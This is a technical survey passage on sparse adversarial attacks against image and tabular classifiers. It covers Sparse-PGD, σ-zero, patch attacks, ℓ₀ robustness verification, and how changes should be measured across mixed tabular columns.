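In this example, which uses invented numbers, a greyscale image has four pixels, all with the value 0.5, and the budget is k = 1. The step sizes are α = 0.1 for the magnitudes and β = 0.5 for the continuous mask.

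| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude p | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Continuous mask m̃ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Mask m | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of the loss with respect to δ | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| New p, projected gradient | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| New p, unprojected gradient | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| New m̃ | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.80 | −0.48 |
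| New mask m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Pixel 1 has the highest score, so the current perturbation is (0.2, 0, 0, 0). The attack computes the loss at this point and its gradient with respect to δ. The gradient is largest at pixel 3, where the mask currently sets the perturbation to zero.

Next, the attack moves each magnitude by α in the direction of its gradient's sign and clips the result to keep the pixel values valid. It can compute this gradient in two ways. The projected gradient is the loss gradient multiplied by m, so only pixel 1's magnitude changes. The unprojected gradient uses σ(m̃) in place of m. Since σ(m̃) is positive everywhere, all four magnitudes change.

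To update the continuous mask m̃, the attack multiplies three quantities for each pixel: the gradient of the loss, the old magnitude, and the slope of the sigmoid. It ignores the projection in this calculation because the projection has no usable derivative. The attack then scales the resulting vector to length 1, multiplies it by β, and adds it to m̃. Pixel 3's value rises by almost 0.5 and passes pixel 1's, so pixel 3 replaces pixel 1 in the mask.

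The new perturbation is (0, 0, 0.3, 0) with the projected gradient and (0, 0, 0.4, 0) with the unprojected one, which had already started to improve pixel 3 before the mask selected it. The projected gradient, however, is better at refining a given choice of pixels because it matches the perturbation that the model receives. Zhong and Liu found that the two gradients complement each other and run the attack once with each.

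The mask changes only when the ranking of the scores changes, so many updates have no effect on it. If the attack hasn't succeeded and the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row, the attack replaces m̃ with random scores and continues.

### Accuracy after 20 changed pixels

Zhong and Liu tested CIFAR-10 models against attacks that could change up to 20 pixels, about 2% of each image. They ran both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each, and counted an image as correctly classified only if all three attacks failed. Most of the models had gone through adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a model during training and trains it to classify the altered images correctly.

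| Attack used in training | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the 20-pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| ℓ₂, ε = 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| ℓ₁, ε = 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| PGD₀ | 2 | 77.5–90.0% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD | 2 | 84.5–89.8% | 36.2–61.7% |

Training against small changes to every pixel hardly helped against large changes to 20 pixels, as expected from the linear examples. Training against ℓ₁ attacks helped a little more, probably because those attacks tend to be relatively sparse.

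A weak attack can make a model seem more robust than it is. One model trained with PGD₀ kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD₀, but only 4.5% under the three combined attacks. The gap was smaller for the best model trained with Sparse-PGD, which kept 81.7% and 84.6% accuracy under the two versions of Sparse-PGD and 61.8% under Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients. Zhong and Liu attribute such gaps to gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them.

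### σ-zero and the smallest successful change

Sparse-PGD looks for any successful attack within a fixed budget. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, instead search for the smallest number of changes that flips the label of each image. They replace the ℓ₀ count with a smooth function:

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + … + δ_d²/(δ_d² + σ)

Here σ is a small constant, not the sigmoid function. With their σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to the sum and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. Unlike the true count, this sum has a gradient that can push small changes towards zero.

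The attack minimises this sum, divided by d, plus a loss that is at least 1 while the model's label is correct and 0 once it is wrong. It therefore focuses first on fooling the model and then on removing changes. Gradient steps rarely make a change exactly zero, so after each step the attack deletes every change smaller than a threshold, initially 0.3. It raises the threshold to delete more changes if the altered image still fools the model, and lowers it otherwise. The attack returns the successful perturbation with the fewest changes that it found.

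Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other sparse attacks on 18 models. They report that σ-zero had the highest success rates, needed the fewest changes and was more efficient. They count colour values instead of pixels, so their counts can't be compared with the 20 pixels above.

Both σ-zero and Sparse-PGD need the model's gradients. An attacker without them can compute the perturbation on a substitute model, but this is much less reliable. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Song and Jung (2026) ran several gradient-based sparse attacks on one ImageNet network, changing roughly 10% of the pixels. Nearly all the attacks succeeded on that network, but the resulting images fooled five other convolutional networks at most 20.27% of the time on average, and five transformers, which have a quite different structure, at most 6.93%.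 Zhong and Liu measured higher rates for Sparse-PGD on CIFAR-10, between 40.0% and 56.7% for two networks, so the risk depends on the data and on how similar the models are.

### Patches

A patch attack is a sparse attack that changes only the pixels inside one contiguous shape, such as a square. The attacker chooses the shape's position and contents. A sticker is an example of a patch. Other sparse attacks can change scattered pixels, much as dead pixels can appear anywhere on a sensor.

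Changing a patch of at most k pixels is a sparse attack with a budget of k. A model that withstands all changes to any 25 pixels therefore withstands every 5 × 5 patch, but the reverse doesn't follow. In a 32 × 32 image, a 5 × 5 patch can occupy 784 positions, while there are nearly 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 25 separate pixels. A guarantee against patches covers only a tiny fraction of these choices, but it can be enough if the attacker can only apply a sticker.

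Zhong and Liu adapted Sparse-PGD to patches by giving a score to each possible position of the shape rather than to each pixel. The mask then contains all the pixels that the selected shapes cover. The same method works with several patches or with other shapes, including the letter A. Croce and colleagues also attack with frames, which run around the edge of the image. A frame's position is fixed, so the attack only has to search for its colours. On a 224 × 224 image, a frame two pixels wide still contains 1,776 pixels.

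A CIFAR-10 model that Zhong and Liu trained against scattered pixels kept 26.7% accuracy under attack with one 5 × 5 patch, while a model trained on such patches kept 55.9%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the patch covers 25 pixels and the earlier test allowed only 20. But the first model's accuracy also fell to 46.7% under attack with two 3 × 3 patches, which change at most 18 pixels.

This result contradicts the 61.7% in the table above. Both figures appear to describe the same model, since they share a training method and a clean accuracy of 89.8%. Any change to 18 pixels is also allowed in an attack on 20, so the model's true accuracy against 20 changed pixels can't exceed 46.7%. The gap is even larger on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, where a model kept 61.2% accuracy when the attacks could change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when the changes were confined to two 10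 × 10 patches, which contain at most 200 pixels. The unrestricted search evidently missed many attacks within its 200-pixel limit.

### Verifying robustness to five pixels

Only a proof can rule out the attacks that such searches miss. FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, looks for such a proof for each image separately.

The verifier starts from a linear lower bound on the margin between the correct label and another label, valid for every image within the budget. Because the bound is linear, sorting the pixels by their largest possible effect gives its minimum over the ℓ₀ ball. If this minimum is positive for every other label, no attack within the budget can succeed. With a budget of five pixels, the bound is often too far below the true margin to prove robustness over the whole ball at once, so the verifier has to split the problem.

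Earlier verifiers split the verification problem using covering designs. A covering design is a collection of sets, called blocks, such that every smaller set of a given size lies inside at least one block. For the four pixels {1, 3, 7, 8}, the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs. A model that is safe against changes to any two pixels in the same block is therefore safe against changes to any of the six pairs. For a budget of five, these verifiers choose blocks so that every set of five pixels in the image lies inside at least one, and they divide any block they can't verify into smaller ones.

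That approach requires each block to contain all the pixels that the attacker changes, but FocusBranch does not. Each of its subproblems has a focus set and a level l, and covers every attack that changes at most k − l pixels outside the focus set. For example, with a budget of k = 4, the focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} and level 2, a subproblem covers an attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only 5 and 6 are outside the focus set, but not an attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because 2, 4 and 5 are outside.

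If the linear bound fails for a subproblem, FocusBranch splits it in one of two ways:

- When the focus set has more than l pixels, a covering design divides it into smaller focus sets at the same level. The example above becomes three subproblems, one for each block.
- When the focus set has exactly l pixels, FocusBranch adds one more pixel and raises the level by one, with a separate subproblem for each pixel it could add. In an image with eight pixels, the focus set {1, 3} at level 2 leads to six subproblems at level 3.

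Verifying a focus set at a low level saves a lot of work. In a 28 × 28 image with a budget of five, verifying one focus set of two pixels at level 2 covers all of the about 79 million sets of five pixels that contain those two. If the bound still fails when all five pixels are fixed, an exact solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that those five pixels are safe. To choose the starting level, FocusBranch first tests a sample of subproblems and picks the level that it predicts will take the least time.

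Deng and colleagues tested a five-pixel budget on handwritten digits and on small greyscale pictures of clothing. They first ran σ-zero and excluded every image for which it found an adversarial example within the budget. The remaining images were candidates for verification, with a time limit of 30 minutes each.

| Type of network | Candidates | Verified by FocusBranch | Mean time | Verified by the strongest earlier method |
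|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 421 | 367 (87.2%) | 75 s | 179 (42.5%) |
| Convolutional | 319 | 274 (85.9%) | 151 s | 196 (61.4%) |

In a fully connected network, every unit receives all outputs of the previous layer, while a convolutional network applies small filters across the image. The percentages exclude images that σ-zero had already broken, so they are higher than the share of all images with a proof. The 367 verified cases on fully connected networks are about 61% of the images that those networks classified correctly. Five of the six fully connected networks had also been trained against ℓ₀ attacks. On the sixth, FocusBranch verified 47 of 68 candidates, and the earlier method verified 9.

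On one fully connected network with 70 candidates, FocusBranch verified 61 images with both ways of splitting, 56 with covering designs alone and 49 when it only added pixels one by one. Part of its lead on that network therefore comes from combining the two. On convolutional networks, the planner used the lower levels less, and FocusBranch benefited from checking many subproblems in parallel, which the earlier method can't do.

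Verifiers soon fail to complete some proofs as the pixel budget or the network grows. With six pixels, FocusBranch verified 367 of 646 candidates (57%) across both types of network. Deng and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 only with three pixels and ten images, and verified four of five candidates. Attacks on CIFAR-10 routinely use 20 pixels, so many of the budgets at which attacks exist are too large for exact proofs.

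### How images differ from tables

The same budget can cover a much larger share of a table than of an image. Five pixels are 0.6% of a handwritten digit, whereas five columns are more than a third of the 14 in the Adult census data. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar values, so a single false pixel often stands out, and its original value can be roughly estimated from the pixels around it. Adjacent columns in a table may be unrelated because their order is arbitrary, so a patch has no direct counterpart there. The closest equivalent is a group of columns from one source, such as all the fields that an applicant fills in.

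| | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Common units | All pixels share one scale, so the same ε applies to each | Columns have different units, and some have no numerical scale |
| Redundancy among neighbouring features | Usually high, because adjacent pixels often show the same surface | Not determined by position; some columns depend on others, such as an instalment on the loan amount |
| Number of features | 784 pixels in a handwritten digit, 50,176 in a typical ImageNet input | Often far fewer, such as 14 columns in Adult |
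| What "unnoticed" means | People don't see the change, or they see it and still recognise the object | The row passes validity checks and looks plausible to anyone who reads it |
| How an attacker gains access to a feature | Editing the file gives access to every pixel; a sticker gives access to one region | Each column may need a different route, such as a form, a database or an outside supplier, and some columns are immutable |

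## The argument for counting changed features in tabular data

Hammoudeh and Lowd favour the ℓ₀ count for tables because the columns differ in type or scale. Mathov and colleagues add that the ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ distances are "compromised by the vastly different feature scales". Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. An ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ budget compares the size of a change in one column with the size of a change in another, which requires a common unit.
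2. Columns such as age and income have no common unit.
3. The categories in a nominal column have no distance between them at all.
4. The ℓ₀ count needs neither a common unit nor a distance between categories.
5. An attacker's effort often goes into gaining control of a field, after which any value is equally easy to write.

Only the last premise is about attackers. The others are about measurement, and statisticians who compare patients or survey respondents face the same problem.

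### Years and dollars

The units in a table can determine which of two changes is larger. Suppose one applicant overstates their age by 10 years and another overstates their income by $100. If the table records age in years and income in dollars, the changes have sizes 10 and 100, so the income change is ten times as large. If the table records income in thousands of dollars instead, the same income change has size 0.1, and the age change is a hundred times as large.

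In the table with dollars, an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 50 allows the false age and forbids the false income. In the table with thousands, the same budget allows any income within $50,000 of the true one. An ℓ₂ budget also lets the attacker trade a smaller change in one column for a larger change in the other. With dollars and ε = 50, an attacker who adds 30 years to the age can still add $40 to the income, since √(30² + 40²) = 50. How many dollars count as much as one year depends only on the units chosen for the table.

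*Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions* (Wilson and Martinez, 1997) describes the same problem in models that label a row by finding similar rows in the training data. If one column runs from 1 to 1,000 and another from 1 to 10, differences in the first usually outweigh differences in the second.

A defender can avoid comparing years with dollars by setting a separate limit for each column, such as 2 years for age and $3,000 for income. This is still a kind of ℓ∞ budget, because dividing each column by its own limit gives a single limit of 1. The first premise therefore holds only for ℓ₂ budgets and for ℓ∞ budgets that apply one ε to the whole table. The defender still has to justify every limit, and for employment type the only possible limits are "no change" and "any change".

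Measuring changes as proportions removes the effect of rescaling a column, but the result still depends on where the scale has its zero. The Canberra distance, one of the alternatives that Wilson and Martinez list, adds up |xᵢ − yᵢ| / |xᵢ + yᵢ| over all columns. For a 40-year-old who earns $40,000, ten extra years contribute 10/90, or 0.11, and an extra $100 contributes 0.001, whether the table uses dollars or thousands of dollars. But a rise from 1 °C to 2 °C contributes 0.33, while the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 33.8 to 35.6, contributes 0.03. Any change from zero contributes 1, so an applicant without earlier loans adds the same amount by claiming one loan as by claiming ten.

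### Dividing by the spread of each column

The usual reply is to divide each column by a measure of its spread before measuring distances. This removes the units, so it no longer matters whether the bank uses dollars or thousands of dollars. But there are several measures of spread, and the choice among them can change how much each column counts relative to the others.

Suppose one very rich customer stretches the range of incomes to $10 million, while the interquartile range, the width of the band containing the middle half of customers, is $40,000. Overstating an income by $50,000 is then a change of 0.005 ranges or 1.25 interquartile ranges. If ages have a range of 80 years and an interquartile range of 20, overstating an age by 10 years is a change of 0.125 ranges or 0.5 interquartile ranges. The age change is therefore 25 times as large as the income change when measured in ranges,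 but the income change is 2.5 times as large as the age change when measured in interquartile ranges.

If the rich customer leaves and the range of incomes falls to $500,000, an attacker with a budget of 1% of the range can misstate an income by only $5,000 instead of $100,000, even though the attacker's abilities haven't changed.

Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, simulated columns with differently shaped distributions and computed the average difference between two rows after scaling. With 500 rows, they got these averages:

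| Distribution | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by range | Divided by interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.13 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Uniform | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Strongly skewed | 0.77 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Two peaks, one at each end | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A typical difference in the two-peaked column is more than five times as large as one in the skewed column under range scaling, but only a third as large under interquartile scaling. The range also tends to grow with the sample size, because larger samples contain more extreme values. Under range scaling, the skewed column's average difference was 0.17 with 50 rows but 0.09 with 500. Scaling by the standard deviation worked much better, with the highest average difference only 1.5 times the lowest. Standardising is therefore a reasonable way to handle different units in numeric columns.

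Van de Velden and colleagues go further and divide each column's distance by its average, so that every column contributes equally on average. This also works for nominal columns, so it is a strong alternative to the ℓ₀ count. If a column has q equally common categories, two random rows differ in it with probability (q − 1)/q, so a change of category gets weight q/(q − 1), which is 2 for two categories and 1.25 for five.

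These weights can be a strange measure of an attack, because an attacker's effort need not depend on how much applicants differ from one another. Suppose 99% of applicants answer "no" when the form asks whether they have ever been bankrupt. Two random applicants give different answers with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, so changing the answer has a weight of about 50, even though ticking the other box is no harder than on any other question. Van de Velden and colleagues designed their distance for exploring data, where a rare difference may deserve a large weight.

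### Distances between categories

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist Stevens classified scales by the changes that leave their information intact. A nominal scale only requires us to determine whether two things are equal, so we can replace its labels with any others as long as different labels stay different. For example, a bank can code its four employment types as 1, 2, 3 and 4 or as 3, 1, 4 and 2. Subtracting such codes is meaningless, as Wilson and Martinez note for colours numbered from 1 to 6.

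*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) gives the example of a fraud detector that takes a payment's amount and sending device as inputs. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201 should count as imperceptible, and the question makes even less sense for a change from an Android phone to an iPhone.

Still, it is too strong to claim that categories have no distance at all, because the training data can provide one. The Value Difference Metric, which Stanfill and Waltz introduced in 1986, compares how often each label occurs among the rows with one category and among the rows with another. In its simplest form, the distance between categories a and b is

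the sum over all labels c of |P(c | a) − P(c | b)|

Suppose 20% of applicants with a temporary contract default, compared with 18% of the self-employed and 5% of those with a permanent contract. The distance from "temporary" to "self-employed" is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, and the distance from "temporary" to "permanent" is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30.

This measure is useful for finding similar customers, but it makes a poor attack budget. It treats a change as large when the change is informative about the label, and those are the changes most likely to change the model's prediction. A budget of 0.1 would let the applicant falsely claim to be self-employed but not to have a permanent contract, even though either lie takes one click on the form. The model could then appear robust because the budget excludes the most useful lie.

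### Which measures survive a recoding

The ℓ₀ count is the number of columns in which two rows differ. It doesn't depend on how each column is coded, as long as different values get different codes. Let gᵢ be such a one-to-one recoding of column i. Then gᵢ(xᵢ) = gᵢ(x′ᵢ) exactly when xᵢ = x′ᵢ, so rows x and x′ differ in the same columns before and after recoding, and the count stays the same.

There is also a converse. Let m(x, x′) be any measure that we compute from the two rows alone, and suppose that no one-to-one recoding of the columns ever changes it. Take two pairs of rows, (x, x′) and (u, u′), that differ in the same columns. We can turn one pair into the other:

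- In a column where the rows of each pair differ, choose a recoding that sends xᵢ to uᵢ and x′ᵢ to u′ᵢ. This is possible because xᵢ and x′ᵢ are different, and so are uᵢ and u′ᵢ. We match the column's remaining values one to one in any way we like.
- In a column where the rows of each pair agree, choose a recoding that sends xᵢ to uᵢ.

Since recoding doesn't change m, it follows that m(x, x′) = m(u, u′). So m can depend only on which columns differ.

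For example, swapping the codes for "permanent" and "unemployed" turns a change from "temporary" to "permanent" into a change from "temporary" to "unemployed". A measure that is unaffected by this swap must give both changes the same size.

If m also treats all columns alike, it can depend only on how many columns differ, but it could still be the square of that number, for instance. We can rule this out by requiring m to be a sum of one term per column, a version of a condition that van de Velden and colleagues place on mixed distances. Then m must be the number of changed columns, up to a choice of unit. If we keep the sum but don't treat columns alike, we get a weighted count, in which each changed column contributes a fixed amount regardless of its new value.

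The restriction to measures that we compute from two rows alone is necessary. The Value Difference Metric also survives any recoding of a column, because it looks up the categories in the recoded training data. Other measures that use the training data survive some recodings but not others:

| Measure | New unit, such as thousands of dollars | Any recoding that keeps the order, such as logarithms | Any one-to-one recoding |
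|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ on raw columns | No | No | No |
| Distance divided by standard deviation, range or interquartile range | Yes | No | No |
| Percentile distance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Value Difference Metric | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ℓ₀ count | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Analysts often replace incomes with their logarithms. In the example with one very rich customer, a change from $50,000 to $100,000 is 0.005 of the range in dollars but 0.075 of the range in logarithms. *Probabilistic Alternatives to the Gower Distance* (2022) defines the percentile distance, which avoids this discrepancy, as the probability that a random value falls between the two being compared. If 30% of customers earn between $50,000 and $100,000, the distance is 0.3 on either scale, and one extremely high income hardly affects it.

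The Value Difference Metric gives the same distances however a column's values are recoded, but it works only for columns with few distinct values. In a column of exact incomes, each value may occur only once, and Wilson and Martinez call the resulting distances nearly useless.

The main objection to the invariance argument is that its requirement is too strong for numeric columns. The proof relies on recodings that nobody would apply to real data, such as swapping $31,000 and $900,000 while leaving all other incomes unchanged. Under Stevens's classification, an ordinal scale allows only recodings that preserve order, so requiring a measure to stay the same under every recoding is reasonable for employment type but excessive for income. The result rules out most alternatives to counting when all columns are nominal and no further data are used, but it also shows that counting ignores the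 order and size of numeric values in a mixed table.

Counting changed features ignores the size of each change, and that size can matter. Suppose one model changes its answer when an applicant adds $1 to their income, and another does so only when the applicant claims an income of $900,000. Neither is robust to one changed feature, but a bank would much rather have the second model.

### Derived and duplicated columns

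The ℓ₀ count doesn't need a unit, but it depends on which columns the table's designer chose to include.

For example, an applicant might have debts of $11,800 and a true income of $29,500. The bank adds a column for the ratio of debt to income, which is 0.40. If the applicant claims an income of $31,000, the bank's software computes a ratio of 0.38, so one false entry changes two columns. A guarantee against any change to a single column would have covered this lie before the bank added the ratio, but it no longer does. An attack with k = 1 could change the income alone and leave the ratio at 0.40, but the bank's software would never produce such a row.

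Each derived column makes the problem worse. If a bank stores annual income, monthly income, an income band and the debt-to-income ratio, a false income changes up to four columns. A guarantee against changes to three columns may not cover this one lie, although it covers lies about any three fields that each fill one column. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of age and age group, which have to change together.

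One remedy is to count the fields on the form and have the model compute the derived columns from them, just as counting whole columns avoids double counting one-hot positions. This makes attacks more realistic because the derived values always match the form fields. Kireev and colleagues instead avoid features that depend on each other. In a dataset of home-loan applications with 33 features, they treat 28 as changeable and independent of one another.

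Changes to two columns with the same content should count as one change only if a single action alters both. If the applicant and the employer each report the applicant's income, an attacker has to falsify two reports, so the right count is two.

Statisticians sometimes use weights to handle redundant columns. *Bayesian mixture modeling for multivariate conditional distributions* (2016) allows a weight of zero for variables that are highly predictive of one another. In an attack budget, a zero weight is risky because the attacker could change that column without using any of the budget. It is safe only if the bank computes that column from others with nonzero weights.

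The Mahalanobis distance takes a different approach and measures changes relative to how the columns vary together:

√(δ V⁻¹ δᵀ)

Here V is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each numeric column and the covariance of each pair. Suppose two standardised columns, such as annual income and monthly spending, have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a distance of 1.03. Raising only one gives 2.29, and raising one while lowering the other gives 4.47. Changing both columns in line with their correlation is therefore a smaller change by this distance than changing only one, whereas the ℓ₀ count is 2 for the first and 1 for the second.

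He et al. use the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an altered row deviates from the usual data. This suits a bank worried about attackers who avoid looking suspicious. But the distance applies only to numerical features, and it can't be computed if one column exactly duplicates another, because the covariance matrix V then has no inverse.

### Gower's distance and weighted norms

The most popular distance for mixed columns is Gower's, proposed in 1971. It computes a distance between 0 and 1 for each column and takes the average. For a nominal column, the distance is 0 if the categories match and 1 if they don't. For a numeric column, it is the difference between the two values divided by the column's range. Gower's paper gives no specific guidance on ordinal columns, but a later proposal treats the positions of the categories as numbers, so with five levels of education, adjacent levels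 are 0.25 apart.

Gower's distance thus keeps the order and size that the ℓ₀ count discards, but it gives nominal columns more influence than numeric ones. D'Orazio (2021), in *Distances with Mixed-Type Variables, some Modified Gower's Coefficients*, illustrates this with a table containing only sex and age, with ages from 15 to 100. Two men aged 15 and 78 have a distance of 0.37, while a man and a woman who are both 15 have a distance of 0.5, so a difference in sex counts as much as an age gap of 85 years. An attack budget of 0.4 would let a 15-year-old claim to be 78 but not change the entry for sex.

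If a table has d columns and all values stay within their observed ranges, changing k columns (an ℓ₀ count of k) gives a Gower distance of at most k/d. A model that withstands every change up to a Gower distance of k/d therefore withstands every such change to k columns. The reverse is false, because an attacker with a Gower budget can also make small changes to all the numeric columns at once.

To reduce the effect of outliers, D'Orazio divides by the interquartile range and caps each column's distance at 1. With an interquartile range of $40,000, overstating an income by $1,000 gives a distance of 0.025 for that column, while any lie of $40,000 or more gives 1. The capped distance therefore treats large lies as the ℓ₀ count does but still reflects the size of smaller ones. D'Orazio acknowledges that this doesn't stop nominal columns from dominating.

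Gower's formula leaves out any column where either row has an empty field, so an attacker can delete an entry and the new row will be at distance zero from the original. Wilson and Martinez describe another mixed distance that avoids this by assigning a distance of 1 whenever a value is missing. But it does so even when both values are missing, so a row with an empty field is at a positive distance from itself. The ℓ₀ count has neither problem as long as it treats "empty" as one of the column's possible values.

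Weights could correct the imbalance between column types. D'Orazio objects that choosing them would be highly subjective, and that adding or removing one column would mean choosing all the weights again. The ℓ₀ count doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since giving every column a weight of 1 is also a choice, and it makes a change to a phone number count as much as a change to a credit score.

Some attacks on tables derive their weights from the data. LowProFool, an attack by Ballet and colleagues, uses a norm that weights each column according to the absolute value of its correlation with the label. Mathov and colleagues consider correlation a poor substitute for an expert's judgement of which columns are important. For example, if both the youngest and the oldest customers default more often than the rest, age may have zero correlation with default even though it helps predict it. LowProFool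 also works only with numeric columns.

He et al. report four measures of an attack: an ordinary distance, the number of changed features, the Mahalanobis distance, and the sum of the changes, each divided by its column's standard deviation. Together these describe a past attack more fully than a single number would. But a guarantee has to specify which attacks it covers, so the defender still has to choose a budget.

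### Control over a field

The premise about attackers is a reason to ignore the size of a change even where it is well defined. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a network in which each column comes from a different sensor. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its column in every row, during both training and prediction. Reporting 60 °C instead of 25 °C takes no extra work, but falsifying a second column means taking over another sensor, so the number of falsified columns is a natural budget for this attacker.

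In other cases, larger changes take more effort. A bank may accept a stated income of $31,000 without question but ask for payslips to support one of $900,000. In their study of Twitter bots, Kireev and colleagues assume that an attacker can buy likes and retweets, so a bigger change costs more. They conclude that the budget for attacks on tables should be measured by the attacker's cost rather than by any distance.

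A guarantee that counts changed features still holds in these cases. If no change to two columns can alter a prediction, then no small change to two columns can either. The guarantee may be stricter than necessary, though, and a model may fail to get one because of attacks that nobody could carry out. Measured attacks call for more caution, because an attack that succeeds by writing an income of $900,000 is little evidence that an applicant could succeed with a believable lie.

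### A sensor table, a credit form and word counts

All the argument's premises depend on the table except the premise that ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ budgets compare sizes across columns, which concerns the formulas.

| Condition | Sensor table | Credit form | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns have no common unit | Yes: degrees, pascals, per cent | Yes: years, dollars, numbers of loans | No: each column counts occurrences |
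| Some columns are nominal | Rarely | Yes: employment type, postcode | No |
| One action changes one column | Yes, if each sensor fills one column | Yes for form fields, no for ratios computed from them | No: one pasted paragraph changes many columns |
| Any value is equally easy to write | Largely, within the sensor's range | Only in fields that the bank doesn't check | No: each further occurrence needs another word |

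The argument works best for the sensor table, because its columns have different units, which is enough to make a single ε arbitrary even if no column is nominal. But the number of changed columns can exceed the number of compromised sensors. If the operator adds a column for the dew point, which is calculated from temperature and humidity, one compromised sensor changes two columns.

The measurement problems are worst for the credit form, because the table mixes units and categories. But the applicant controls only some of the fields. Counting changed features works well for fields the bank doesn't check, but poorly for income that it will compare with payslips.

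Tables of word counts give little reason to prefer the ℓ₀ count. Mathov and colleagues class them as homogeneous, like images. The columns share a unit, so their changes can be added up, and the ℓ₁ distance is the number of words the attacker inserts plus the number they delete. Replacing one word with a synonym gives an ℓ₁ distance of 2. Pasting in a harmless paragraph of 80 different words may change 80 columns, but it takes a spammer only a few seconds.

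## Attacks on tabular models: valid changes and measured results

An attacker who can write any value into k columns can also produce rows that could never exist. To find out how vulnerable a model is in practice, we first need rules for which changes are valid. Three kinds of rule cover most tables:

- Every column contains a permitted value, and every one-hot group contains exactly one 1.
- Immutable columns keep their original values.
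- Dependencies between columns still hold, so a person's year of death can't come before their year of birth.

The domain D in the definition of the ℓ₀ ball already takes care of permitted values. If I is the set of immutable columns and Ω is the set of rules that link columns, the valid changes to at most k columns are

V(x, k) = { x′ in B₀(x, k) : x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in I, and x′ satisfies every rule in Ω }

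V(x, k) is part of the ball, so a guarantee for the whole ball covers every valid change. But an attack that succeeds only outside V(x, k) is no evidence that a real attacker could succeed.

Dependencies between columns can force an attacker to change more of them. Suppose a record gives 1950 as the year of birth and 2010 as the year of death. An attacker who wants to change the year of birth to 2015 has to change the year of death too, so no valid attack with k = 1 can make this change.

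Mathov and colleagues express permitted values and dependencies in a single condition:

P(X = x′ | y) > t

Here X is a random row, y is the true label and t is a small threshold. The condition rules out a row with 2.5 children, and also a row whose birth and death years are each plausible but in the wrong order. It depends on the true label, so an applicant who would default can't copy the row of a customer with a spotless record, because such rows are rare among defaulters.

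The condition may also reject genuine applicants with an unusual combination of values. Nobody knows the probability of an exact row, since most rows in a table with dozens of columns occur only once. Mathov and colleagues suggest estimating this probability with a statistical model such as a Bayesian network, but their attack doesn't calculate it.

### An attack without validity rules

Silva and colleagues show what happens when an attack ignores these rules. They trained CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, to detect attacks on computer networks from four columns: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. Before the attack, the model was 99.3% accurate on the 1,000 test rows they targeted.

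HopSkipJump, one of their attacks, comes from image research and needs only the model's labels. It wrote values of up to 247,739 into the one-hot positions for the connection state, where only 0 and 1 are valid. A valid table of 1,000 rows has 1,000 non-zero entries in these positions, one per row, but the attacked table had more than 8,000. Most connections were therefore in several states at once. A decision tree can't detect this because it only checks whether each value is above or below a threshold, and 247,739 is on the same side of the threshold as 1.

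HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the model's predictions. Silva and colleagues also ran a version that repairs each row at the end, by rounding integers and keeping only the largest entry in each one-hot group, and it changed 42.9%. Valid changes may be able to flip more rows than this, because the repair can undo a successful attack and the search doesn't resume afterwards.

Attacks that follow a table's rules can do more damage than attacks that ignore them. A2PM, which respects the table's structure from the start, changed 89.2% of the predictions and reduced accuracy to 11.3%. It took 0.17 seconds for all 1,000 rows, compared with more than three minutes for HopSkipJump.

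This doesn't show how many columns an attacker needs to change. The model uses only four columns, and A2PM could change all of them, moving numeric values by up to 20% and replacing categories with a probability of 0.8. A row with a new protocol and a new connection state may describe different traffic, and the original label may then be wrong.

Another attack, zeroth-order optimisation, didn't change any predictions. It estimates gradients by making tiny changes to the input and measuring how the output changes. Most tiny changes don't affect a tree ensemble's output, so the estimated gradients are zero and don't show how to change the input to alter the prediction.

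Silva and colleagues combine their results into a robustness score from 0 to 100 that gives less weight to implausible rows. This weighting reduces the 81.8% for HopSkipJump to 0.12%, so the model scores 83, or "very robust", against the attacks without validity rules. Discounting invalid rows makes a model look safe unless the tests also search for valid ones. When the tests use A2PM and the repaired attacks instead, the average score is 65, and the score based on only the strongest attacks is 13.

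### A sparse attack on tables, step by step

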